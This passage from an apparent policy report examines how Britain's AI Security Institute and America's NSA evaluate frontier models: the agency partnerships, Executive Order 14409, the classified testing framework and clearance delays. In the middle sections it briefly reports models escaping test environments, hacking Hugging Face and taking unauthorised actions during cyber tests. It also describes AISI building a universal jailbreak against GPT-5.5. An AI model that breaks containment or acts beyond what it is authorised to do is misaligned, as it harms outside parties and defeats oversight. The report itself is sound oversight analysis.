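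Narayan named the departments that would define a threshold but did not confirm that one existed. His answer also left out hacking, the subject on which AISI and the NCSC work together most visibly. In July, AISI moved into the Cabinet Office, one of the departments he named. The move may make it easier for a worrying result to reach the right person, but the government's published summary of the reorganisation doesn't mention thresholds.

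### What has Dstl contributed?

Dstl ought to be AISI's most useful partner on chemical and biological weapons, but very little is public about its work with the institute. In his Munich speech, Kyle said that AISI "will collaborate" with Dstl to assess models' dual-use scientific capabilities, which could help with either legitimate science or weapons. Ten days later, he described the collaboration in the present tense in a letter to the Commons committee. He didn't describe a test that Dstl had designed, say how many of its scientists were involved or give a result.

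Later official statements add almost nothing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that the NCSC and "defence science agencies" work closely with the institute to monitor developments, address cyber threats and build resilience. These agencies presumably include Dstl, though the factsheet doesn't name it. On its blog, AISI credits the NCSC with joint work on safeguards and on cyber defence. None of the post summaries there names Dstl, including those for two October 2026 posts on biological AI.

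Secrecy could explain the gap. Dstl (2025) notes in its annual report that some of its work has to stay inside government because it is sensitive, and AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods. If Dstl's scientists have used classified files to advise AISI on its choice of tasks, neither organisation could describe the advice publicly.

It's also possible that Dstl has done little. It has more than 5,000 staff, but its main customer is the Ministry of Defence, and a few meetings a year with AISI would be enough for a minister to speak of close collaboration. Dstl is a plausible source of evaluators, but nobody outside government can assess what it has done so far.

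AISI's work with companies and nonprofits is much better documented. Besides the 2023 partners, Beaumont mentioned a red-teaming exercise on AI agents with the company Grey Swan that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. The fuller record doesn't show that outside partners do more of the work than Dstl, because a security company has strong reasons to advertise a contract with AISI, while a government weapons laboratory has good reasons to keep quiet.

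### How good are the results?

The best public evidence that AISI's tests are useful comes from the developers. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities and the tests it went through. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, a model released in spring 2026, has a section on AISI's testing of the cyber safeguards, separate from the one on other outside red-teaming.

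The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for that model, a single method that gets past its safeguards on many different requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified for the test, including ones where the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

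Beaumont wrote that AISI's 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, used system cards to compare Britain's AISI with its American counterpart, CAISI. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer also judged that AISI had more influence within the British government than CAISI had within the American one, partly because of AISI's partnership with the NCSC and the backgrounds of its leaders.

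The comparison is good evidence that AISI finds weaknesses that developers take seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the skill of CAISI's staff, whom Transformer itself ranked among the strongest technical people in Washington. AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and the Trump administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. Developers write the cards and decide whom to credit, so CAISI may have reported weaknesses that never appeared in them.

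The cards also don't show how much the security agencies contributed to AISI's success. The NCSC works with AISI on safeguards, so it may deserve some of the credit. But AISI's technical staff come mostly from AI laboratories and universities, and finding a jailbreak depends heavily on knowing how language models respond to prompts. The results are evidence that a civilian institute that can call on security specialists can do this testing well, but they are much weaker evidence that the specialists could have done it themselves.

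### Did the turn to security narrow the institute's work?

Critics took the new name, and later the new director, as signs that the institute was giving up on safety. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw Beaumont's appointment as a step towards security and defence "and away from safety".

Khlaaf, who had led Trail of Bits' work with the Taskforce, had objected to the partnership with Dstl as soon as Kyle announced it. She was by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. She argued that the models were unsafe for that purpose because they had security weaknesses and could leak sensitive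 training data. She feared that superficial tests, carried out in the name of security, would get such systems approved before they were ready.

Her interpretation went beyond what Kyle announced. He said Dstl would help assess whether models had dangerous scientific abilities, which is different from approving them for the armed forces. But the government has published so little about Dstl's work that it can't easily reassure anyone who shares her suspicion.

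Kyle defended the narrower remit by arguing that other DSIT programmes already dealt with bias, and that AISI's scientists were not politicians and should not decide what counted as discrimination. He also said the institute would keep studying how AI could escape human control, an outcome he called "catastrophic". Beaumont later described the remit as "clearer" and "more focused".

AISI's publications since then mostly support them. In February 2026, AISI announced the first 60 research projects in a £27 million programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In April it published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, and a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In June it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. None of this fits a narrow definition of national security.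 In its annual report that July, DSIT still described the institute as dedicated to "AI safety and security research". AISI did lose its work on bias and free speech, but the broader retreat from safety that Hersey expected has not happened.

Khlaaf also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry, and the change of name did not settle that objection. AISI depends on companies to give it their models and has no power to demand one before release. Kyle had promised in Munich that its tests would not be "a barrier to market access".

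In 2025, Anthropic said that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, including unreleased versions, along with internal security information. But in September 2026, it declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the decision had caused concern in the government and at AISI.

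Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations at the time doesn't fully explain the refusal, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. A few weeks before the refusal, AISI had also disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Ticong found no stated reason for treating the newer model differently. AISI's connections with GCHQ and the NCSC were not enough to get it access to the model before release.

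## How did the NSA come to lead US testing of AI hacking ability?

The United States also began with a civilian body in charge. From 2024 until spring 2026, the Commerce Department's centre dealt with the AI companies and coordinated the testing, with help from several agencies, including the NSA. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models are good enough at hacking that the government needs to examine them early.

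### Testing under a civilian lead

When General Nakasone announced the AI Security Center in September 2023, he was mostly concerned with AI that the government was adopting. The Associated Press's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) linked the Center's mission to the growing use of AI in American defence and intelligence systems. According to the U.S. Army, the Center would bring together the NSA's existing AI security work and cooperate with companies, national laboratories, universities and some foreign partners. It made sense to include evaluation methods in the remit, since adopting AI safely requires them. But checking a system that the military plans to use is a different job from testing a company's new model before release.

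In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI gave the NSA 120 days to develop, through its AI Security Center, fast and systematic classified tests of whether models could detect, create or worsen offensive cyber threats. The agency had to coordinate with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The memorandum also made the institute the AI companies' main point of contact for voluntary testing, so the companies would deal with a civilian body while the NSA did the classified testing.

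The deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Trump took office and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The memorandum was a separate document, and it's unclear whether it is still in force. NIST's page about TRAINS, the interagency taskforce on testing, still cites the memorandum as the taskforce's basis, but that sentence dates from 2024, even though NIST updated the page in May 2026. In June 2026, Trump issued his own memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11. The NSA's current role in pre-deployment testing comes from the executive order he issued that month, so it doesn't depend on whether Biden's memorandum is still in force.

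The civilian institute chaired TRAINS from its start in November 2024, and the NSA had no special status in it, even on hacking. The taskforce's other subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. That growth shows other agencies were willing to join a civilian-led group, though NIST's announcement includes no joint test results.

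CAISI's other advantage was that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024 to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies with agreements to five. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that CAISI would study versions of the models with weakened safeguards or none, to see what they could do. Testing would take place in classified environments. CAISI's remit is unclassified, so it would presumably have needed partners such as the NSA for this testing. The Business Software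 Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the agreements and called CAISI "the right institutional home" for evaluation.

The announcement disappeared within days. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. The agreements may have been unaffected, but by then the White House was arguing about whether CAISI should be doing this work.

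### Why did Mythos set off a dispute?

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the model found more than 10,000 zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to a small group of organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so a private company was deciding who could use a tool that any intelligence service would want.

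Hacking had been one of many subjects at CAISI. After Mythos, some national security officials wanted to move the evaluation of new models to the intelligence agencies. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the Washington Post story *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that the administration was "sharply split" and that one person called the argument a "knife fight". According to MEXC's summary of the story, *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, had proposed a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. Commerce officials opposed the proposal.

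National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, rather than a civilian standards body, should evaluate a model that can find and exploit flaws by itself. The agencies had plenty of specialists in cybersecurity and AI, and would probably examine the risks more closely than the Commerce Department, which was trying to help American companies compete with China. Some people in the agencies wanted testing to be mandatory.

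Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, gave them some support. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, he argued that the NSA had to have the most capable hacking tools. That is a good reason to give the NSA early access to models, but not necessarily to have it run the evaluations. Himes thought Commerce should have a role too.

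Commerce officials replied that CAISI already had a robust evaluation system and had hired AI experts with advanced degrees. They also thought companies would be less willing to hand over their models to an intelligence agency, and that other countries would see the testing as part of an American weapons effort. Their point about expertise was good, because drawing out a model's full ability is mostly machine-learning work. Their point about trust was more speculative. Civilian status doesn't guarantee access, as Britain's AISI later found with Mythos 5.1.

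Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, took a position between the two. He thought the intelligence agencies should obviously take part, given what they know about hacking, but he didn't want them to control the whole process. Companies also worry that their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and the NSA isn't expert in those. This is a convincing argument against putting the agencies in charge of a centre that evaluates models for every kind of danger, but a much weaker one against the NSA leading on hacking alone, which is roughly what Trump later ordered.

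A third group of officials wanted as little testing as possible. When Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might test models much as it tests new drugs, the White House chief of staff distanced the president from the idea within hours. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, saying he worried that the order could weaken America's lead in AI. The lobbying firm BGR relayed reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had raised concerns.

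Trump signed a revised order in private twelve days later. BGR found the two texts substantially the same, with two notable differences. The government's early access to a model fell from up to 90 days to up to 30, although some companies had wanted 14. The new text also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies had to consult, where the draft had named only the director of NIST. This gave Commerce a more senior role in the process, but not control of it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, identified another change, a new clause stating that the order did not create a mandatory system, though the draft had not created one either.

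### Section 3 of the order, step by step

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is the full text of the order. Section 3 deals with testing and begins with a classified benchmarking process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tests that lets evaluators compare models. The order required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build this process together within 60 days and to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and, through NIST, the Secretary of Commerce.

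The Treasury's place on the list is surprising, since it had done little work on AI. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from the newsletter horizonlaunchpad, links its inclusion to worries about the financial system and says the order takes the department beyond its historic scope. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes the group as led by the NSA, but formally the NSA shares the job of building the benchmark equally with the other two.

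At the next step, the order gives the NSA's director the power to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials, but none of them can veto the decision. Neither Commerce nor NIST is on this second list, so CAISI, which has more experience of testing these models than most of the agencies involved, has no guaranteed say.

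The order is not entirely clear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as giving the director both roles, and objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while the government still makes the final decision.

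The agencies could easily misjudge whether a model meets the threshold. The real threshold is classified, but suppose it required a model to complete a simulated attack like AISI's The Last Ones in at least half of its attempts. Mythos Preview, with three successes in ten, would have fallen short, and its newer version, with six, would have passed, even though the difference could be luck. The agencies would need many more attempts, or a better measure than the number of successes, before they could rely on such a threshold.

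The remaining steps are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does.

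On AISI's timetable, 30 days would cover the automated tests and a follow-up by hand, but full expert red-teaming would barely fit. The 14 days that some companies wanted might have left time only for the automated tests, while 90 days would have been ample. The Congressional Research Service lists too short a review among the ways the system could miss a risk, along with companies declining to take part and criteria that cover too few models.

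A review shortly before release may also come too late, because a dangerous model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A developer may also use a dangerous model internally for months without planning to release it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants the government to clarify that companies should disclose any model above the threshold, whatever its stage of development.

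Developers take a risk when they hand over an unreleased model, because a copy or a detailed description would be valuable to a rival or a foreign spy. The order therefore subjects government access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure. It also requires protection against insiders, such as an official who copies a model before leaving for another company, and limits on how the government may use what it receives. The agencies had to write the rules themselves. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting this sensitive material in federal systems could make those systems a target.

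Finally, the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a compulsory system, but it does not ban licensing. Another part of the order preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, so the government can still restrict a model if one of those laws allows it.

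### What is CISA's part?

CISA helps to build the benchmark and design the voluntary framework, and the NSA's director has to consult CISA's director before deciding about the threshold. This gives the civilian defenders of hospitals and power companies a say in how the government measures hacking ability. They may well worry about a model that can break into only old, badly maintained systems, even though an intelligence agency might not find that model impressive.

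Most of CISA's tasks under the order concern defence. It had 30 days to issue binding instructions on protecting civilian federal networks, and to expand services that use AI for defence. It also had to help other agencies, states and local organisations get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order's examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. CISA received this work after deep cuts to its staff.

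The Treasury also had to consult CISA and the NSA about a clearinghouse through which government and industry would coordinate searches for software flaws, check the findings and distribute fixes. The White House launched it in July. This work uses AI models to protect software and may teach the agencies about the models' abilities, but it isn't an evaluation of them.

### The June action against Anthropic

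On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models without waiting for the benchmark. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, but in this case Anthropic had to withdraw the models from the public altogether. It had launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model intended for general use, only three days earlier. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the action to concern about technologies essential to American national security and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

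Commerce made this decision separately from the process in section 3, under different powers and while the agencies were still working on the benchmark. It doesn't appear to have been the NSA's idea, since parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the decision had raised questions about whether Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon influenced it.

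Two weeks later, the White House got another company to change its launch plans. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, and launched the model more widely in July after the administration agreed. That month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quoted two people who said the government was now choosing who got early access to the latest models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

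The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies could hardly regard the framework as voluntary after this. The think tank firmly opposes Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, and it publicly called the limited release "bad news". Still, Commerce and the White House made these decisions, which show that the administration was willing to control releases but are very little evidence of how the NSA would use its new role.

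### What is in the August framework?

On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete and had met the deadline. According to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The administration also kept the framework from the public, although it is not classified, and both parties criticized that decision.

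The framework's known contents come from people who attended White House briefings the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either those capabilities or those risks. The executive order's threshold concerns only hacking. "National security risks" could also include help with biological weapons, for example, so the framework may allow the government to review models for dangers that the NSA knows much less about.

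Axios also reported that the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could access them, and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in a review, so the NSA's director would decide which models were covered but might not run the whole evaluation. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to the public, because an earlier one may be weaker or have different safeguards, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

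The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. A practical reason for treating them differently is that the order's system of early access for trusted partners assumes a developer can control who uses a model. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more important for a powerful open model than for a closed one.

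Officials seem to have recognised this. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies the government might include open-weight models later. Meanwhile, the civilian institutes were doing some of the testing, including a joint test of Kimi K3. That model trailed the best American ones, but if an open model catches up before the government changes the rule, the exclusion will be much harder to defend.

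Some executives at the briefing complained that they had received little guidance, according to Mitchell. Others thought this was natural for a framework that would change with the technology. Companies with less advanced models were unlikely to be part of it.

### What was operating by December 2026?

The NSA was in talks with the leading developers by late August. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke publicly about the talks but didn't name any companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. DiMolfetta cautioned that Kosiba's remarks did not show that the programme was fully operational. Kosiba's wish for access to "all the models" may have stemmed as much from NSPM-11 as from the testing programme. That memorandum required intelligence and defence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.

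In October, the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction might help explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI in September, though there is no public evidence that it does.

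The fullest account of the NSA's activity came in early December, when VandeHei reported that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. He added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". If he is right, the NSA was doing a good deal of testing by then. But he didn't name the models, describe the tests, or explain whether companies had submitted the models under the August framework or the government had gained access some other way. He also attributed the rejections to the administration and not to the NSA, so it is unclear who made them.

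VandeHei gave one example of the companies and the NSA working together. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, the codes that keep data secret. The companies discovered this through their own research, not through the NSA's benchmark. Their willingness to tell the NSA counts against the Commerce officials' prediction in May that putting an intelligence agency in charge would drive companies away. However, the companies were still telling CAISI too, and they had seen by then what could happen to a company that fell out with the government.

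The news alarmed the NSA, partly because China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and VandeHei could not find out whether all of them did.

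## How do clearances and classified testing work?

The NSA's hacking benchmark is classified, so anyone who works on it needs a clearance. Even a cleared person needs a reason to see each classified file, which officials call a "need to know".

### The clearance levels

The United States grades secrets by the harm a leak could do. Leaking Secret information could cause "serious damage" to national security, and leaking Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". Applicants for a clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and an official then uses the findings to decide whether to grant the clearance, a stage called adjudication. Only American citizens can get a full clearance. In rare cases the government gives a foreigner with unusual expertise limited access to particular information, but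 not to Top Secret material.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that the government keeps in separate compartments, usually to protect the source or technique behind it. It isn't a level above Top Secret. A person with the right clearance still needs a further approval and a briefing for each compartment, and may know nothing about compartments they aren't approved for. Much of the NSA's work is compartmented, so a new tester would need more than a Top Secret clearance to take part in it.

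Britain's Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) is mainly for people who work near likely terrorist targets, and would be little help to an evaluator who needed secret files. The Security Check (SC) is for Secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) is for Top Secret. The British government's *National security vetting* also requires DV for any access to Top Secret "codeword" material, which is roughly equivalent to American compartmented material. People who aren't British can sometimes get clearance, but GCHQ hires only British citizens. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, says applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years for SC and around ten for DV.

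| Level | What it allows | What investigators check | Official time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Secret | Secret files that the job requires | Questionnaire, criminal, credit and employment records | 85 days on average |
| US Top Secret | Top Secret files that the job requires | The same in more depth, with interviews of the applicant and people who know them | 148 days on average |
| US access to SCI | Particular compartments of intelligence | Usually the Top Secret checks; some agencies, including the NSA, add a polygraph (lie-detector) test | No separate figure |
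| UK CTC | Work near people or sites at risk from terrorists, or with information useful to them | Identity, employment, criminal and MI5 records | Target: 85% of cases within 25 days |
| UK SC | Regular access to Secret material, occasional supervised access to Top Secret | The CTC checks, plus credit and financial history | Target: 85% of cases within 25 days |
| UK DV | Regular access to Top Secret material | The SC checks, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees | Target: 85% of cases within 95 days |

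### How long does vetting take?

The American times in the table come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council, which oversees vetting across the government, measured them in the first three months of 2026, counting from an agency's first request for information to the recorded decision. A year earlier, a Top Secret case took 206 days. The council wants to cut the averages to 40 days for Secret and 75 for Top Secret.

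These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases. For the investigation stage alone, the council now publishes figures with and without them. In the spring of 2026, Top Secret investigations took 67 days on average without the slowest tenth and 82 days with it. The slowest tenth must have averaged more than 200 days, before anyone had made a decision. People with complicated lives, including many who have studied or worked abroad, are likely to be in that group.

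Staff of private companies wait longer. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Its latest figures for industry, as reported by ClearanceJobs, were 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret. Adjudication took more than half of that time. ClearanceJobs (2026) had earlier warned that polygraph backlogs and complex cases could make a Top Secret application take a year or longer. The NSA does its own vetting, so its times may differ.

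The American numbers may not be very reliable. Jones writes in *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, a recruiter's blog post, that Congress's audit office, the GAO, found 86% of the timeliness statistics it analysed to be inaccurate. In a summary, the GAO reports that agencies missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process.

Britain publishes less about how long vetting takes. The National Audit Office found that in April 2022 the vetting service finished only 7% of Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days, against its target of 85%. Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, told Parliament that the service had recovered and was meeting all its targets. Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, repeated the assurance but declined to give detailed figures, saying they could prejudice national security. If the targets haven't changed, at least 85% of DV cases now finish within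 95 days, but the public can't tell how long the others take. The Institute for Government warns in *Government security vetting* that DV can take more than six months.

### A classified evaluation, from access to findings

The best public record of a classified evaluation is about nuclear weapons. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It wanted to know whether people could use the model to help develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

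The NSA's procedure is not public, so outsiders have to infer most of the steps from the NNSA's work and from the general rules for handling secrets.

Evaluators start by getting access to the model, which DiMolfetta pointed out could mean access to a service that the company controls or to a copy inside a government system. The company's service is probably quicker to set up, but the government can lose it overnight, as parts of the NSA did with Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. The NNSA's testers worked in a government environment. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, they used Amazon servers that the Energy Department already had for Top Secret work. Amazon has partnered with the intelligence agencies since 2013, and that partnership opened the way for classified material in Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

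A copy on a government network has drawbacks too. Engineers use up testing time installing it and getting it working. The developer may also keep changing its own version in the meantime. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) relayed a report that the White House had agreed not to interfere with A/B testing, in which developers compare variants of a model while they are still building it. By the end of a 30-day review, the government could be testing a version that the developer has already replaced.

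The kind of access evaluators need depends on whether the test questions are classified. *Getting Started With Classified*, a guide from Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, tells staff to work with classified information only on an approved classified network or an approved stand-alone computer. The guide is about computers in general, but it clearly rules out typing a classified question into a company's ordinary service. To test a model with classified questions, evaluators have to run it on an approved system. Unclassified questions can go through the company's service, so a sensible team would probably run most of its tests that way and keep the classified system for the few that need it.

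CAISI may already divide its work this way. Its agreements allow for testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but not how many, if any, took place in those environments.

The model's answers need protection as well. Under Sandia's rules, staff who aren't sure how a document should be classified must treat it as being at the highest level the system handles until a derivative classifier, who has the authority to decide, has reviewed it. An evaluation can produce thousands of long transcripts, so this review could easily become a bottleneck. In nuclear testing, American law also treats some information about nuclear weapons as classified no matter who produces it, so a model could in principle give a classified answer to an unclassified question.

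Only people with the right clearance and a need to know may read these transcripts, so the developer's uncleared engineers can't, even though they know the model best. Suppose the model keeps stopping halfway through a simulated attack because somebody set its memory limit too low. One of its developers might recognise the problem from a page of the transcript, while the government's testers could spend days looking for the cause or record the failure as a lack of hacking skill.

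The last step is to give the developer something its engineers can use. Executive Order 14409 is vague about this step, directing the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the only case in which both the method and some results are public.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts from examples supplied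 by the NNSA, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. They repeated the cycle to make the classifier more precise.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. The lack of false alarms is also only weak evidence that they are rare. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations could still make no mistakes on 80 of them. In real use, the classifier did raise false alarms, including on conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified those as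 harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

The NNSA was helping to build a safeguard here rather than reporting a model's test results to its developer, but an agency could put other secret findings into unclassified form in a similar way. If a model had completed a classified attack, the NSA might send the developer an unclassified task that needed the same skill. There is no public evidence that it has done so. It would also have to work much faster than the NNSA, which spent a year red-teaming before it began to develop safeguards with Anthropic.

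### A 30-day test with a specialist missing

The executive order's early-access period lasts up to 30 days. Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 March, and the NSA discovers that nobody on its team can fine-tune it, so the testers can't draw out its full ability. Managers find someone with that skill the same day.

If that specialist is new to government, the average Top Secret case would take until 27 July, almost four months after the NSA's access ended on 31 March. Someone from a private company would wait until 30 October, based on DCSA's figure for industry. Even if the government met its 75-day target, the specialist would miss the entire test.

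Now suppose the specialist already has a clearance and works elsewhere in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives a time of up to two days for accepting an already vetted person who moves within the department. The specialist could start on 3 March and have 28 days with the model. They might still need a briefing for a particular compartment, and their current boss would have to agree to the move.

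British newcomers would do little better. If their DV clearance took the target 95 days, they would wait until 4 June. The department that wants them must then make its own decision based on the vetting service's findings, a step that took the nuclear regulator 12 days on average (ONR, 2024). Departments can request faster vetting in up to 3% of cases, and testing a frontier model would be a good reason to do so. SC clearance within 25 days would leave a few days for testing, but newcomers could work only with Secret material and have occasional supervised access to anything higher.

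About 80% of people going through American vetting can start work before the full investigation ends, on a preliminary decision based on quick checks. For Top Secret-level posts, that decision took 24 days on average in the latest figures, so the specialist could begin on 25 March. But permission to start work doesn't by itself give access to Top Secret files, so the specialist might spend the last six days on unclassified tasks, such as writing software for the testers.

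The time it takes to clear new staff is the strongest practical argument for using existing staff. The government would have to clear a newcomer in 15 days to leave even half of the 30-day period for testing, and clearances take so much longer than that that errors in the official statistics hardly matter. But the argument only works if the government already employs someone with a clearance who can fine-tune a frontier model. A cleared expert in breaking into networks could start on time but wouldn't have the skills for the job.

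It also favours people who already have clearances, wherever they work, more than security agencies as such. A civilian institute can put its machine-learning staff through vetting months before it needs them, which would remove most of its disadvantage in speed. For some posts, AISI already sponsors successful applicants for SC and then DV, and doesn't expect them to have either when they apply. The NSA's advantage is greatest in an emergency, when a model turns out to have an ability that nobody had thought to hire for.

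### The costs of working in secret

American AI research depends heavily on people from other countries, and the citizenship rule shuts nearly all of them out of classified testing. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, and can start the clearance process only after becoming a citizen. An agency that looks for evaluators among cleared citizens therefore chooses from a much smaller group than AI companies do.

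The British rules are looser, but they still exclude recent arrivals. A researcher who moved from Paris to London in 2021 would normally meet the residence requirement for SC in 2026, but not the one for DV until about 2031. AISI limits the effect by requiring these higher clearances only for some jobs. Its application form also asks whether candidates are citizens of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the five countries that share intelligence most closely, but the advertisement gives no reason for the question.

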